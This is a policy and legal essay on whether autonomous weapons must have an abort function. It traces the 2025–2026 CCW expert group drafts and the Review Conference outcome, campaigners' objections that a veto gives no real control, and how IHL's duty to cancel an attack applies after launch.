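The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised the text repeatedly. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version dated 12 May 2025. According to the ICRC's working paper, both that version and the December one would have restricted autonomous weapons to targeting military objectives by nature. The restriction was no longer in the text by July 2026.

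The chair issued a new version on 5 June 2026. According to the United Nations transcript of the session's opening, he incorporated it into the draft final report that he circulated on 7 July, so the June and July drafts have the same substance. Shortly before the group adopted its report, Human Rights Watch (2026) summarized the July draft's four control measures as a responsible chain of command, operational restrictions, a guarantee that only a human can change the weapon's target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon.

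That summary suggests a somewhat stronger clause than the December one, because a battery running down does not really count as an ability to neutralize a weapon. But the summary is only a paraphrase, and the draft may have kept the self-disarming mechanisms as an alternative. India complained in September that users may not always be able to deactivate a weapon in time, which suggests that the clause still contained some requirement of timeliness.

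In August, the chair circulated further suggestions that changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", so "human" applied only to judgement. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase might suggest continuous human control over the weapon. The United Kingdom said human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance may require. Greece accepted the new order because the text still made clear that people exercise the control.

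If control can be automatic or indirect, a self-destruct timer that staff set before launch may count as control, even though no one can change the outcome afterwards. Bangladesh warned that the words "directly or indirectly" could make human involvement merely remote or procedural. It also complained that wording such as "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional.

On 3 September, the chair issued a revised draft without the paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, he removed it because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. The deactivation clause posed the same dilemma, since some governments would not have supported a firm verb, but a soft one let each state decide for itself.

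The report is dated 4 September 2026, but the group adopted it in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) and the comparison in Hankyoreh 21 describe what the group removed. The table compares their accounts with the earlier drafts.

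| Safeguard | December 2025 | June and July 2026 | Final report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability to stop or disarm the weapon | Timely deactivation and/or a self-disarming mechanism | Ability to deactivate or neutralize | Not among the reported deletions; wording unclear |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Included | Included | Removed |
| Weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters | Included | Included | Accounts conflict |
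| Review of later modifications | Included | Included | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned in these terms | Included | Removed |
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Included | Included | Removed |
| References to design and development | Included | Included | Removed |

It is therefore unclear whether the deactivation clause survived, or in what form. Neither Human Rights Watch nor Hankyoreh 21 lists it among the deletions. In den Bosch later told states that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgement and includes "relevant measures", so some list of measures evidently remained, but it may not have included deactivation.

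Conflicting accounts of another item are a reason for caution. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye referred on 4 September to a paragraph 36(d) on mission parameters. Hankyoreh 21 reports that the published text no longer contains the rule against changing those parameters without human action or approval. The group may have removed the rule during the final night, after Türkiye spoke, and could have changed the deactivation clause then too. The text of the report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, would settle both questions.

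### What the deletions mean for stopping a weapon

The deletions would weaken the clause even if it survived intact. The removal of design and development may matter most. An abort function needs a receiver, a secure channel and software that responds to the command. Engineers have to build these in long before anyone uses the weapon, because a commander cannot add them on the day of the attack. A text that covers only use can require the commander to choose another weapon, but it gives the manufacturer no direct reason to include an abort function.

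The limit on engagements would have worked as a fail-safe for weapons that fire repeatedly. If a ship's gun is allowed three engagements and starts to mistake airliners for missiles, the limit stops it after the third, whether or not the crew has noticed. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked the chair to restore the limit. The ICRC argued that a number gives concrete guidance on the scale of an operation and does not merely duplicate the other limits.

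*Mission parameters* include the settings that automatic safeguards depend on. If software can extend a 90-minute search on its own when it has found nothing, the time limit no longer guarantees that the search will end. Reviewing modifications, as the rule requires, would have caught a similar problem earlier, because an update that changes when a weapon aborts may make a safe weapon unsafe.

The longest argument was about predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Russia, India and Israel said that some of these terms were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied with definitions. Predictability, for example, would mean being able to reliably anticipate a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. Türkiye said that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody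 was asking for it.

Pakistan had the stronger argument in that exchange, since the ICRC's own paper called only for "adequately" predictable and reliable functions. But neither the draft nor the definitions specified what counted as adequate, so a state with an unreliable weapon could have formally complied. The loss of traceability is probably more serious for aborts. Nottingham defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Without such records, investigators may never learn whether an operator sent an abort command, whether the munition received it, or why it attacked anyway.

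Human Rights Watch also regrets that the report's final text drops the reference to ethics and narrows its scope from international law in general to IHL. But it considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiations because the text still describes the weapons, affirms the need for human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law.

### What the Review Conference decided

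Support for a treaty grew quickly during the last year of the group's work. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. That was a majority, but the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision.

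The transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting records two recommendations from the expert group to the Review Conference. States should consider and endorse the agreed elements, without prejudging the nature of any instrument, and should decide by consensus how the work would continue. Austria accepted the report as a solid basis but complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It warned that another mandate for discussion alone would not resolve the remaining disputes. Russia welcomed the report and repeated that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

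At the Geneva conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort for a binding protocol, according to the legal news service Jurist. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, Løvold reports, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

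The majority then gave up one element after another to keep Russia and the United States on board. The protocol became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold reports that Russia objected to both expressions. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

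The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument. States will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. It is unclear whether the conference also endorsed the elements that the expert group had agreed in September.

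### The legal force of these texts

None of these texts obliges a state to build an abort function. The December draft recorded only provisional agreement, on the understanding that no part had consensus until the whole text did. The September report reached consensus, but France reminded the group that the text was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one. Portugal, which supported the text, said that the group was neither codifying nor developing international law. The November decision sets diplomats' work for two years and imposes no duties on armies.

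A government that fields a munition nobody can stop therefore does not break the law merely by disregarding the deactivation clause. Anyone who wants to challenge the weapon has to rely on existing IHL and show, for example, that a particular attack was indiscriminate or that its planners neglected a feasible precaution. The September report may help, because it records that states with very different positions agreed on the need for control and human judgement. However, Türkiye stated that the text creates no new obligations, and the United States insisted that control is not a legal standard, so the report offers only limited support.

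The texts may have more influence on policy. A defence ministry can write the December clause into its purchasing requirements now, and replace "and/or" with "and" for any weapon that has a command link. The drafters who meet in 2027 will also probably start from the September elements, so supporters of a duty to stop will have to win back some of the safeguards they thought they had secured in June.

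Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that consented to it. Løvold concludes that governments serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to act outside the convention, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. A treaty made elsewhere could require an abort function in every autonomous weapon without Russian or American agreement, but neither country would be likely to join.

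## The view that an abort function cannot make these weapons acceptable

Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of 270 organizations, and Human Rights Watch, which helped to found it, want operators to be able to stop autonomous weapons, but a treaty that put an abort function in every such weapon would not satisfy them. They argue that a person who can only object to an attack often has too little time or information to do so. They also argue that a machine should never kill people because its sensor readings match a profile, even if the abort function works perfectly.

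### What they would prohibit and what they would require

*Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a Stop Killer Robots briefing for diplomats, proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or do not allow meaningful human control. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful if their users understood them well enough and limited where and for how long they operate.

The ICRC would also ban weapons that target people. The British organization Article 36 gives the example of a target profile based on a heat shape that could match anyone. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons Policy Brief* (2020) had already called such weapons unacceptable in themselves.

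It is harder to say which weapons do not allow meaningful human control. *Box IV* (2026), a Stop Killer Robots statement to the expert group, says that realistic simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. The campaign believes that many of the more complex ones could never be under meaningful control. An abort button would not make such a weapon acceptable, because its users would not know when to expect trouble.

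The munition in the running example targets radars, not people, although its warhead would probably kill a radar's crew. Its users can also shrink the search, so the design would probably fall outside both bans, but the planned mission is more doubtful. Human Rights Watch's *Statement CCW Group Governmental Experts Online Consultations* (2025) said that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", because they have to weigh civilian harm in a situation that changes quickly. It gave no figure, but a commander who activates a 90-minute search over 400 square kilometres would probably fail that test.

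These critics still want operators to be able to deactivate the weapons. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, lists the operator's ability to intervene among the components of meaningful control, alongside predictability, reliability and limits on time and area. On 1 September 2026, Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the draft text's reference to the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026).

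### A moral argument and an argument about control

The moral argument applies to weapons that target people:

1. It is wrong to kill a person unless a human being who understands what that death means has decided on it.
2. A weapon that targets people from sensor data kills without a human decision about the particular person.
3. An abort function allows somebody to prevent the killing, but if nobody uses it, the weapon still kills without such a decision.
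4. An abort function therefore cannot make these weapons acceptable.

The argument about control applies to every autonomous weapon:

1. Using force is acceptable only under meaningful human control.
2. Control is meaningful only if a person can judge the target and act on that judgement in time.
3. An operator who has only a veto usually cannot do this.
4. An abort function therefore does not usually make an autonomous weapon acceptable.

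Better engineering could not answer the moral argument. A faster link or a sharper camera might prevent more wrong attacks, but the weapon would still kill without a human decision whenever nobody intervened. The argument about control rests on the claim that an operator with a veto usually cannot judge the target in time, which experiments and accident records can support or undermine. Someone can accept either argument and reject the other.

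### Whether a veto gives real control

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) ranks five ways of sharing control between a person and a program. When it was published, Noel Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars critical of autonomous weapons.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal |
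| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

The munition in the example is at level 4 while its link works, because the operator has at most the 12 seconds of the dive to object to a particular target. If the link fails, the munition is at level 5. Sharkey also wants a means of rapid abort at level 1, where a person has already judged the target but may need to respond to a late change.

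Sharkey's main objection to level 4 is that the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, which undermines the presumptions in IHL that protect civilians. Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. A veto reverses this presumption, because an operator who is in doubt must order an abort within 12 seconds to stop the attack. Designers could restore part of the presumption by making the munition break off in doubtful cases, but that would again rely on the machine's judgement.

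A veto also makes the operator's silence hard to interpret. The operator may have agreed with the attack, hesitated, looked away or lost the signal. The munition strikes in every case, whereas a weapon that needs approval does not strike if the operator is silent.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the operator examines a share *p* of targets in time and recognizes a share *d* of the wrong ones among those. When approval is necessary, the operator also approves a share *a* of the targets without having examined them. The share of wrong attacks that go ahead is:

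- with a veto: 1 − *pd*
- with approval: *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Requiring approval instead of allowing a veto reduces the share of wrong attacks that go ahead by (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*), where *p* is the share of targets the operator examines and *a* is the share of the rest they approve anyway. In a hypothetical case, the operator examines 60% of targets, recognizes 90% of the errors among them and approves 75% of the rest without examining them. Of 100 wrong attacks, 46 go ahead with a veto and 36 with required approval. If the operator approves every lawful target they examine, requiring approval also blocks 10 of every 100 lawful attacks, because the operator neither examines nor approves those targets.

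The advantage disappears if operators approve everything they are shown, because *a* is then 1. Sharkey rejects level 3 for a similar reason, which is that people tend to trust the computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. The advantage also shrinks as operators examine more targets. Human Rights Watch accepts that the value of a "kill switch" depends on how long the operator has to intervene, so the case against a 12-second veto does not necessarily apply to a ten-minute one.

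Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that critics are wrong to look to the operator for control. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway?* describes an imagined strike that kills six noncombatants and argues that the designers and the campaign planner could have exercised control much earlier. This is a fair criticism of judging a weapon by its abort button alone. But Human Rights Watch's point about control at the time of attack concerns events that a designer cannot know about in advance, such as a minibus parking beside a targeted radar.

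### The operator as someone to blame

An operator may be blamed for a weapon's failure even if the abort function gave them little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person nearest a failure in a complex automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. That person may absorb the blame for a failure they could barely influence, which protects the system's reputation.

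One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank, and for weeks managers had tolerated the clogging that set off the accident. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

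Elish briefly mentions a closer parallel to an abort function. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The driver, who had been watching a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime. Blaming the driver had some basis, and the operators at Three Mile Island also made mistakes. Neither case involved a weapon, but they make it plausible that an inquiry into a wrong strike would focus on the operator who did not press the button.

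*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon remains open to moral blame, because the commander had a choice and could foresee that the weapon might make errors. Blaming the commander would spare the operator some undeserved blame, but it would not give anyone more control over the strike. In another statement to the expert group, Stop Killer Robots (2026) said that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful control.

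### Whether a machine may kill people on sensor data

According to *A Hazard to Human Rights*, respect for human dignity depends on how the decision to use force is made as well as on the result. Human Rights Watch argues that machines cannot understand the value of a life or feel compassion, and that they reduce their victims to data points. It says this objection would apply even to a weapon that made no mistakes, though it considers such a weapon extremely unlikely.

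The campaign therefore objects when diplomats treat human control only as a way of complying with IHL. In PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025), Roos Boer of the Dutch peace organization PAX, speaking for the campaign, regretted that the expert group had dropped a general prohibition on using weapons without such control. An abort function might stop unlawful attacks, but the campaign also objects to a machine lawfully killing an enemy soldier.

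The philosopher Susanne Burri has replied that a weapon running an algorithm is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. This reply works against the claim that the weapon itself is disrespectful. It works less well against the philosopher Robert Sparrow's view that the disrespect lies in nobody deciding whether the target should live or die. Unlike a lion, the weapon is sent by people who could have made that decision.

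Artillery poses a harder problem for the moral premise. A gun crew that shells a trench does not consider each soldier in it, but few people think this makes the shelling wrong. Supporters of a ban can answer that the crew has at least decided to attack the people in that trench at that moment, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may not know that its targets exist. That difference is real, but it is smaller when the weapon searches a single trench for two minutes.

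The proposed ban also does not fully fit the premise. The munition in the example may kill a radar's crew without anyone having made a decision about them, and the ban would allow this because the target profile represents the radar. Supporters could say that the munition does not reduce the crew to data because it never detects them, but killing people without detecting them may not seem much more respectful.

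An attentive operator poses a further problem for this view. If an operator watches a clear picture of an armed man for five minutes, considers aborting and deliberately lets the attack continue, the operator has arguably decided on the man's death. To reject this weapon as well, its critics have to say that picking people out by a profile is wrong in itself, even when a person reviews the result. That argument would apply equally to software that only recommends people as targets. Human Rights Watch criticizes such software but does not class it as an autonomous weapon, because a person still has to act.

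### The practical replies

Even an imperfect veto can save lives. If operators stop only three wrong attacks in ten, the people those three attacks would have killed survive. Human Rights Watch and Sharkey do not dispute this, since both want an abort function, but they worry that armies will treat it as permission to use weapons they would otherwise have restricted.

If an abort function stops 30% of wrong attacks, a commander who trusts it and extends the search from 90 minutes to about 129 cancels the whole benefit, because a longer search produces more wrong attacks. Whether commanders would do this is an empirical question. If they kept the original limits, the abort function would be a clear gain.

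Singapore's point about the speed of air defence is also an objection to any rule that demands approval, since a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds. Sharkey's levels make no exception for air defence. Human Rights Watch, however, would prohibit only the most problematic weapons, and it notes that systems such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun have had limited targets, areas and periods of operation. A gun like Phalanx could stay lawful under tight limits, with a crew able to switch it off between engagements. It would still need those limits because a defensive system can mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile, as Patriot batteries did in Iraq in 2003.

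The most serious practical reply is that a ban would remove safer weapons along with dangerous ones. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because they feel no fear or anger. Human Rights Watch answers that they would also lack the human inhibition against killing. If a particular weapon did kill fewer civilians than the alternatives, though, banning it on the moral premise would expose those civilians to greater risk so that a human being made the decision, and supporters of a ban need to defend that openly.

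*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) raises the related objection that it seems paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems and then limit what they can do in order to satisfy demands for control. Supporters of a ban would accept those limits, since they want people to give up some of the advantages of autonomy.

Human Rights Watch also doubts that armies would use the weapons only in safe conditions. Proponents of cluster munitions said they could be used safely against tanks in a desert, but states then used them repeatedly in cities and towns. The comparison partly applies to abort functions, because an army could switch off the requirement for a supervised link once supervision became inconvenient. But cluster munitions scatter explosives over a wide area wherever they are used, while some autonomous weapons might be precise. The history therefore supports firm rules on use more strongly than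 it supports a ban on every design that could be misused.

### Findings that would change their minds

Evidence about operators could change the argument about control. If realistic trials showed that operators with a 12-second veto caught nearly all wrong attacks, even when tired and after hundreds of correct attacks, critics could no longer call the veto nominal. They would have less reason to oppose supervised weapons that attack objects, provided users also understood the weapons and kept them within limits. A long record of armies keeping such weapons away from towns would weaken the comparison with cluster munitions. Trials in which operators missed most errors would strengthen the case for requiring operators to approve attacks, but only if they did more than approve whatever the program proposed.

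None of these findings would change the demand to ban weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) treats that ban as an ethical matter as well as a legal one, and Human Rights Watch has said that a perfect record would not remove its objection. A philosophical argument might have more effect. If supporters of the ban came to believe that a commander who activates a weapon decides on the deaths that follow, much as a gun crew does, they would have to give up the claim that nobody decided on those deaths.

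## Does the duty to cancel an attack continue after launch?

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I is the closest existing rule to a duty to abort. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The clause makes no exception for weapons already in flight. It also does not specify the equipment an attacker would need to cancel an attack, and much of the legal dispute about abort functions comes from that omission.

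### The wording of the clause

The treaty requires attackers to do what is feasible when they verify targets and choose weapons, but it does not qualify the duty to cancel in the same way. Customary law does, and the ICRC's formulation requires parties to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. Neither version can oblige an operator to do the impossible, so both lead to the same result once the operator can no longer stop the munition. The customary wording may require more before that point, since "everything feasible" could include keeping a radio switched on.

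Cancelling an attack means calling it off, whether or not it has begun, while suspending it means interrupting it and perhaps resuming it later. A loitering munition makes suspension practical because it can circle until a road is empty.

The cancellation clause does not specify who has to notice that an attack has become unlawful, whereas the duties to verify targets and choose weapons fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC wrote that the duty to cancel falls above all on the people who carry out the attack, such as an airman who has orders to machine-gun troops on a road but finds only children going to school. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds a reason for treating these people separately from the planners in the ICRC's commentary on a 1973 draft, where the ICRC noted that the planners' observations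 may have been partly wrong and that circumstances may have changed profoundly since.

The airman could see the road, but the operator of the example's munition may have no picture of the target, even while an analyst at another headquarters watches on video as a civilian convoy approaches it. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it stated that the duty extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. On that understanding, the analyst has no duty to cancel, and the operator has none until a warning arrives. If no other rule applied, an army could avoid the duty by keeping its operators uninformed. The ICRC rules this out by requiring attackers to keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

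The munition's own sensors might also detect the convoy. IHL places duties on people, not machines, so a sensor reading that nobody receives probably does not make anything "apparent" in the legal sense. But a commander who relies on the munition to avoid civilians needs good reason to think it will.

It is also unclear how strong the evidence must be to trigger the duty to cancel. Before an attack, doubt weighs against attacking, though states disagree about how much doubt rules an attack out. According to Sari, Norway allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United Kingdom protects the target only where the doubt is substantial. The cancellation clause reverses the test, because it applies when the attack appears to be *unlawful*.

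Suppose that after launch, new information lowers an operator's confidence that the target is a military radar from 95% to 45%. The Norwegian standard would not allow an attack to start at 45%. But that figure hardly makes it apparent that the object is civilian, so if only the cancellation clause applied after launch, the attack could arguably continue. Sari argues that the duty to verify the target lasts until the weapon engages it. If so, an operator who can still intervene must not let the attack go ahead at 45%.

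### When the attack begins

Lawyers have proposed several starting points for an attack by an autonomous weapon. Boulanin and colleagues considered the moments when the weapon is activated, when it identifies a possible target and when it selects one for the use of force. The ICRC chooses activation. Diego Mauri, a legal scholar whom Sari cites, holds that a weapon attacks when it releases force against a selected target. Jonathan Kwik, another legal scholar, warns that the narrowest approach, which treats every firing as a separate attack, would practically rule these weapons out. This is presumably because a person would then have to decide on each firing.

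The point at which an attack begins matters less for the duty to cancel than for the other rules on attack, because people can cancel an attack before it begins. The operator probably has to call off the mission if they learn an hour after launch that refugees have filled the search area, even if the attack would begin only when the weapon dives.

The ICRC and Sari disagree about what users can judge before the munition has selected a target. The ICRC requires users to assess, before activation, every strike the munition could make anywhere in the area during the 90 minutes, allowing for foreseeable changes. Sari objects that the duty to verify concerns the particular object the attacker is about to hit. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether a sensor has detected a launcher or a lorry. Nobody can finish verifying the target at activation,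 because there is no particular object to check yet. Sari thinks nobody can finish assessing proportionality then either, because the harm around a target depends on which target it is.

Sari concludes that these precautions continue after activation and that attackers can take them in several ways. The munition can send its sensor data to a person, who makes the assessment. It can make the assessment itself, although Sari accepts that current AI lacks the judgement that proportionality requires. Or its designers can program it to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would severely limit its military use. Sari finds that the verification rule does not reserve this work for people, but that a person must take part if this is feasible and would make the result more reliable, other things being equal.

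This would allow a munition's automatic disengagement to count as compliance with the law. The ICRC, however, holds that technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor-based fuze do not in themselves satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. Boulanin and colleagues reported that some states similarly held that fail-safe and self-destruct mechanisms cannot replace the evaluation that planners have to make.

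Sari objects that, on this position, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, because only people may make legal assessments and they cannot complete them before activation. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion, arguing that the law requires attackers to exercise discretion, which automated systems cannot do. The ICRC and most states do not accept it.

The ICRC's partial answer is that the commander does not need to know which radar the munition will hit if everything that could trigger it is a military radar far from any civilians. This is why the ICRC wants strict limits on targets, time and area. The answer fails where the sensors may confuse a radar with something else or where civilians may arrive. In those cases, Sari is right that somebody or something still has to check after activation. Both sides accept that precautions continue after launch,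 but they disagree about whether a machine may take them.

### Whether attackers must keep a way to cancel

A duty to cancel would achieve little if attackers could escape it by using weapons that nobody can stop. The ICRC therefore infers from this duty that autonomous weapons need to be designed so that users can monitor the circumstances, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time to cancel or suspend an attack.

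For weapons that do not allow an attack to be cancelled after launch, the ICRC's fallback is a self-disarming mechanism. This makes sense as a safeguard against abandoned munitions, but it is difficult to derive from a duty to cancel, because a 90-minute timer cannot stop a wrong attack in the fortieth minute.

The structure of Article 57 also counts against an implied duty to keep a means of cancelling. A separate clause, Article 57(2)(a)(ii), covers the choice of weapons and requires only feasible precautions. If the duty to cancel required a weapon that people can stop, attackers would need one even where that clause excused them. Sari recounts that the negotiators also rejected an absolute duty to ensure that targets are military objectives, because they thought it unrealistic. They are unlikely to have created, without saying so, an absolute duty to use weapons that people can stop.

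The accepted use of artillery supports the same conclusion. In its 1998 statement, Britain also assumed that sometimes nobody will have the practical possibility of cancelling an attack.

Despite these objections, attackers probably have a narrower legal duty to use whatever means they have of cancelling an attack, and to keep it available unless they have a good reason not to. The law does not require every weapon to have such a means. An operator with a working link can cancel the attack, but loses that ability by switching off the transmitter or leaving the console. Doing either without a military reason would be hard to reconcile with a duty to do everything feasible.

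### Constant care and the choice of weapon

Article 57(1) requires parties to take constant care to spare civilians "in the conduct of military operations". The British military manual interprets this term as broader than attacks, including the movement and deployment of forces. The duty of constant care therefore applies throughout the munition's flight and search, even if the attack begins only with the dive.

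The precautions that constant care requires depend on the risk. During a search near villages, it might require an officer to assign someone to watch the area, make sure that warnings reach the operator and end the mission if the roads fill with people. The duty is too general to establish that a munition must have a receiver. Its main effect is that an army still has obligations to civilians during the search.

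The clause on choosing weapons is a stronger basis for a duty to use an abort function, because it applies before launch, while the commander still has alternatives. Planners must take all feasible precautions in their choice of means and methods to avoid or at least minimize incidental civilian harm. In the ICRC's view, this may sometimes require them to choose an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that does not. The ICRC applies the same comparison to weapons that are not autonomous. An attacker cannot excuse the lack of human intervention by saying the weapon was too fast if another feasible weapon would have let a person intervene.

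Much then depends on what is feasible. In its online casebook, the ICRC acknowledges that feasibility remains controversial in many cases because both military and humanitarian considerations may count, including how important and urgent it is to destroy the target.

The best counterargument is an analogy with precision-guided weapons. IHL imposes no general duty to buy or use them, even though they often spare civilians whom unguided bombs would kill. If armies may still drop unguided bombs, it would be odd to require an abort function in every loitering munition.

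The comparison with precision-guided weapons rules out a general duty to use weapons with an abort function, but a duty can still arise in particular attacks. A manual on air and missile warfare, completed by experts in 2009 at Harvard's initiative, states that there is no specific obligation to use precision-guided weapons, but that some attacks cannot comply with the law without them. When a guided weapon is available, feasible to use and likely to reduce civilian casualties, the commander must use it or protect civilians equally well in another way. The same reasoning applies to an abort function. Precision and an abort function also address different dangers, because a more accurate munition will still kill the passengers of a bus that has just parked beside the radar.

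Because armies have no duty to buy abortable munitions, a commander may have none to choose. An army could in theory limit its commanders' options by buying only cheaper munitions that cannot be aborted. The ICRC's wider comparison makes this less useful, because a crewed aircraft or artillery with a forward observer may also let a person hold back. If nothing in the arsenal would make the attack lawful, the army must not carry it out.

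### Attacks whose effects nobody can limit

Article 51(4)(c) prohibits attacks that use a method or means whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. According to the ICRC, this includes weapons whose effects people cannot control in time or space. A weapon that nobody can stop after launch is not necessarily covered, because its effects may still be limited. Nobody can stop a shell in flight, for example, but its effects end with the explosion and reach only as far as the blast and fragments.

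The munition in the example has a boundary and a timer, which limit its effects even without a link. Whether those limits are tight enough depends on what lies inside them. A boundary around 400 square kilometres may satisfy the law if the area is desert, but almost certainly does not if it contains a city.

The missing function matters more if the munition has no timer and remains armed after it lands, because nothing then limits how long it endangers people. A mechanism that disarms it might be the only way to make its use lawful. The 1907 rule on naval mines followed similar reasoning.

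An attack can also be indiscriminate because of what may trigger the weapon. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to attack troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Adding an abort function would not automatically make this attack lawful, because the prohibition applies to the decision to launch. A commander who expects the weapon to select buses can rely on an operator to abort the attack only if the operator will dependably check each vehicle in time, in which case the operator is largely choosing the targets.

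These rules govern how people use a weapon. Whether a weapon is unlawful in itself depends on all its normal uses, so a radar-hunting munition without an abort function is not unlawful in itself if its makers designed it for naval warfare and it works well there. A munition may be unlawful in itself if it is so unreliable or opaque that its users cannot predict its effects, which is a question for a weapons review.

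### Four cases

The readings lead to different results in the running example. On the ICRC's reading, the attack starts at activation and people have to assess every possible strike. On Sari's reading, the precautions continue until the munition has selected its target, and either a person or the munition may take them. On a narrower reading, which the British statement supports, only people who can still act have a duty to cancel. Lieblich and Benvenisti would presumably reject all four missions because a machine selects the target in each one.

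An hour into the search, the munition begins to dive on a genuine military radar. The operator, who still has a working link to the munition, sees a convoy of civilian buses draw level with the radar. If the expected civilian deaths would be excessive, then under all three readings the operator must cancel or suspend the attack, because the operator knows about the danger and can act on it.

If the radar protects an entire front, the expected deaths may not be excessive, but suspending the attack may still cause very little military disadvantage. A convoy 500 metres long, moving at 40 km/h, takes about 81 seconds to clear a danger zone 400 metres across. The munition has half an hour of searching left, so a commander who could spare the passengers by waiting a minute and a half needs a good reason not to wait, such as evidence that the radar is about to switch off and move.

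The readings have different consequences if the convoy enters the search area before the munition has found anything. On the ICRC's reading, the attack is already under way, so the user has to reconsider the possible strikes and may need to shrink the boundary or end the search. On Sari's reading, nobody can apply the rule of proportionality until the munition has selected a target, but somebody or something must be able to apply it then. On the narrower reading, one convoy in 400 square kilometres does not yet make it apparent that the attack will be unlawful. The duty of constant care would still require the operator to keep track of the convoy.

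Suppose a navy sends a munition over empty sea to find an enemy warship's radar, and has no link through which to recall it. All three readings allow this if the navy has good reason to believe that no civilian ship will come near a target. The ICRC would also require a mechanism that destroys or neutralizes the munition if it finds no target. Sari would rely on the munition to tell a warship's radar from a merchant ship's navigation radar.

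But the sea has to stay empty for the whole search. A merchant ship travelling at 20 knots covers about 56 km in 90 minutes. To be sure that none could enter the search area, the navy would have to know about every ship in roughly 14,500 square kilometres, which is 36 times the search area. With a ten-minute search, the figure falls to about 1,000 square kilometres. A patrol aircraft might be able to monitor an area of that size, so in this case a short time limit does more to make the attack lawful than a link would.

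If a munition is over a town for 90 minutes without a communications link, then on the ICRC's reading the commander would have to be satisfied in advance that it could not make an unlawful strike on any street at any point in that time. This is practically impossible in an inhabited town.

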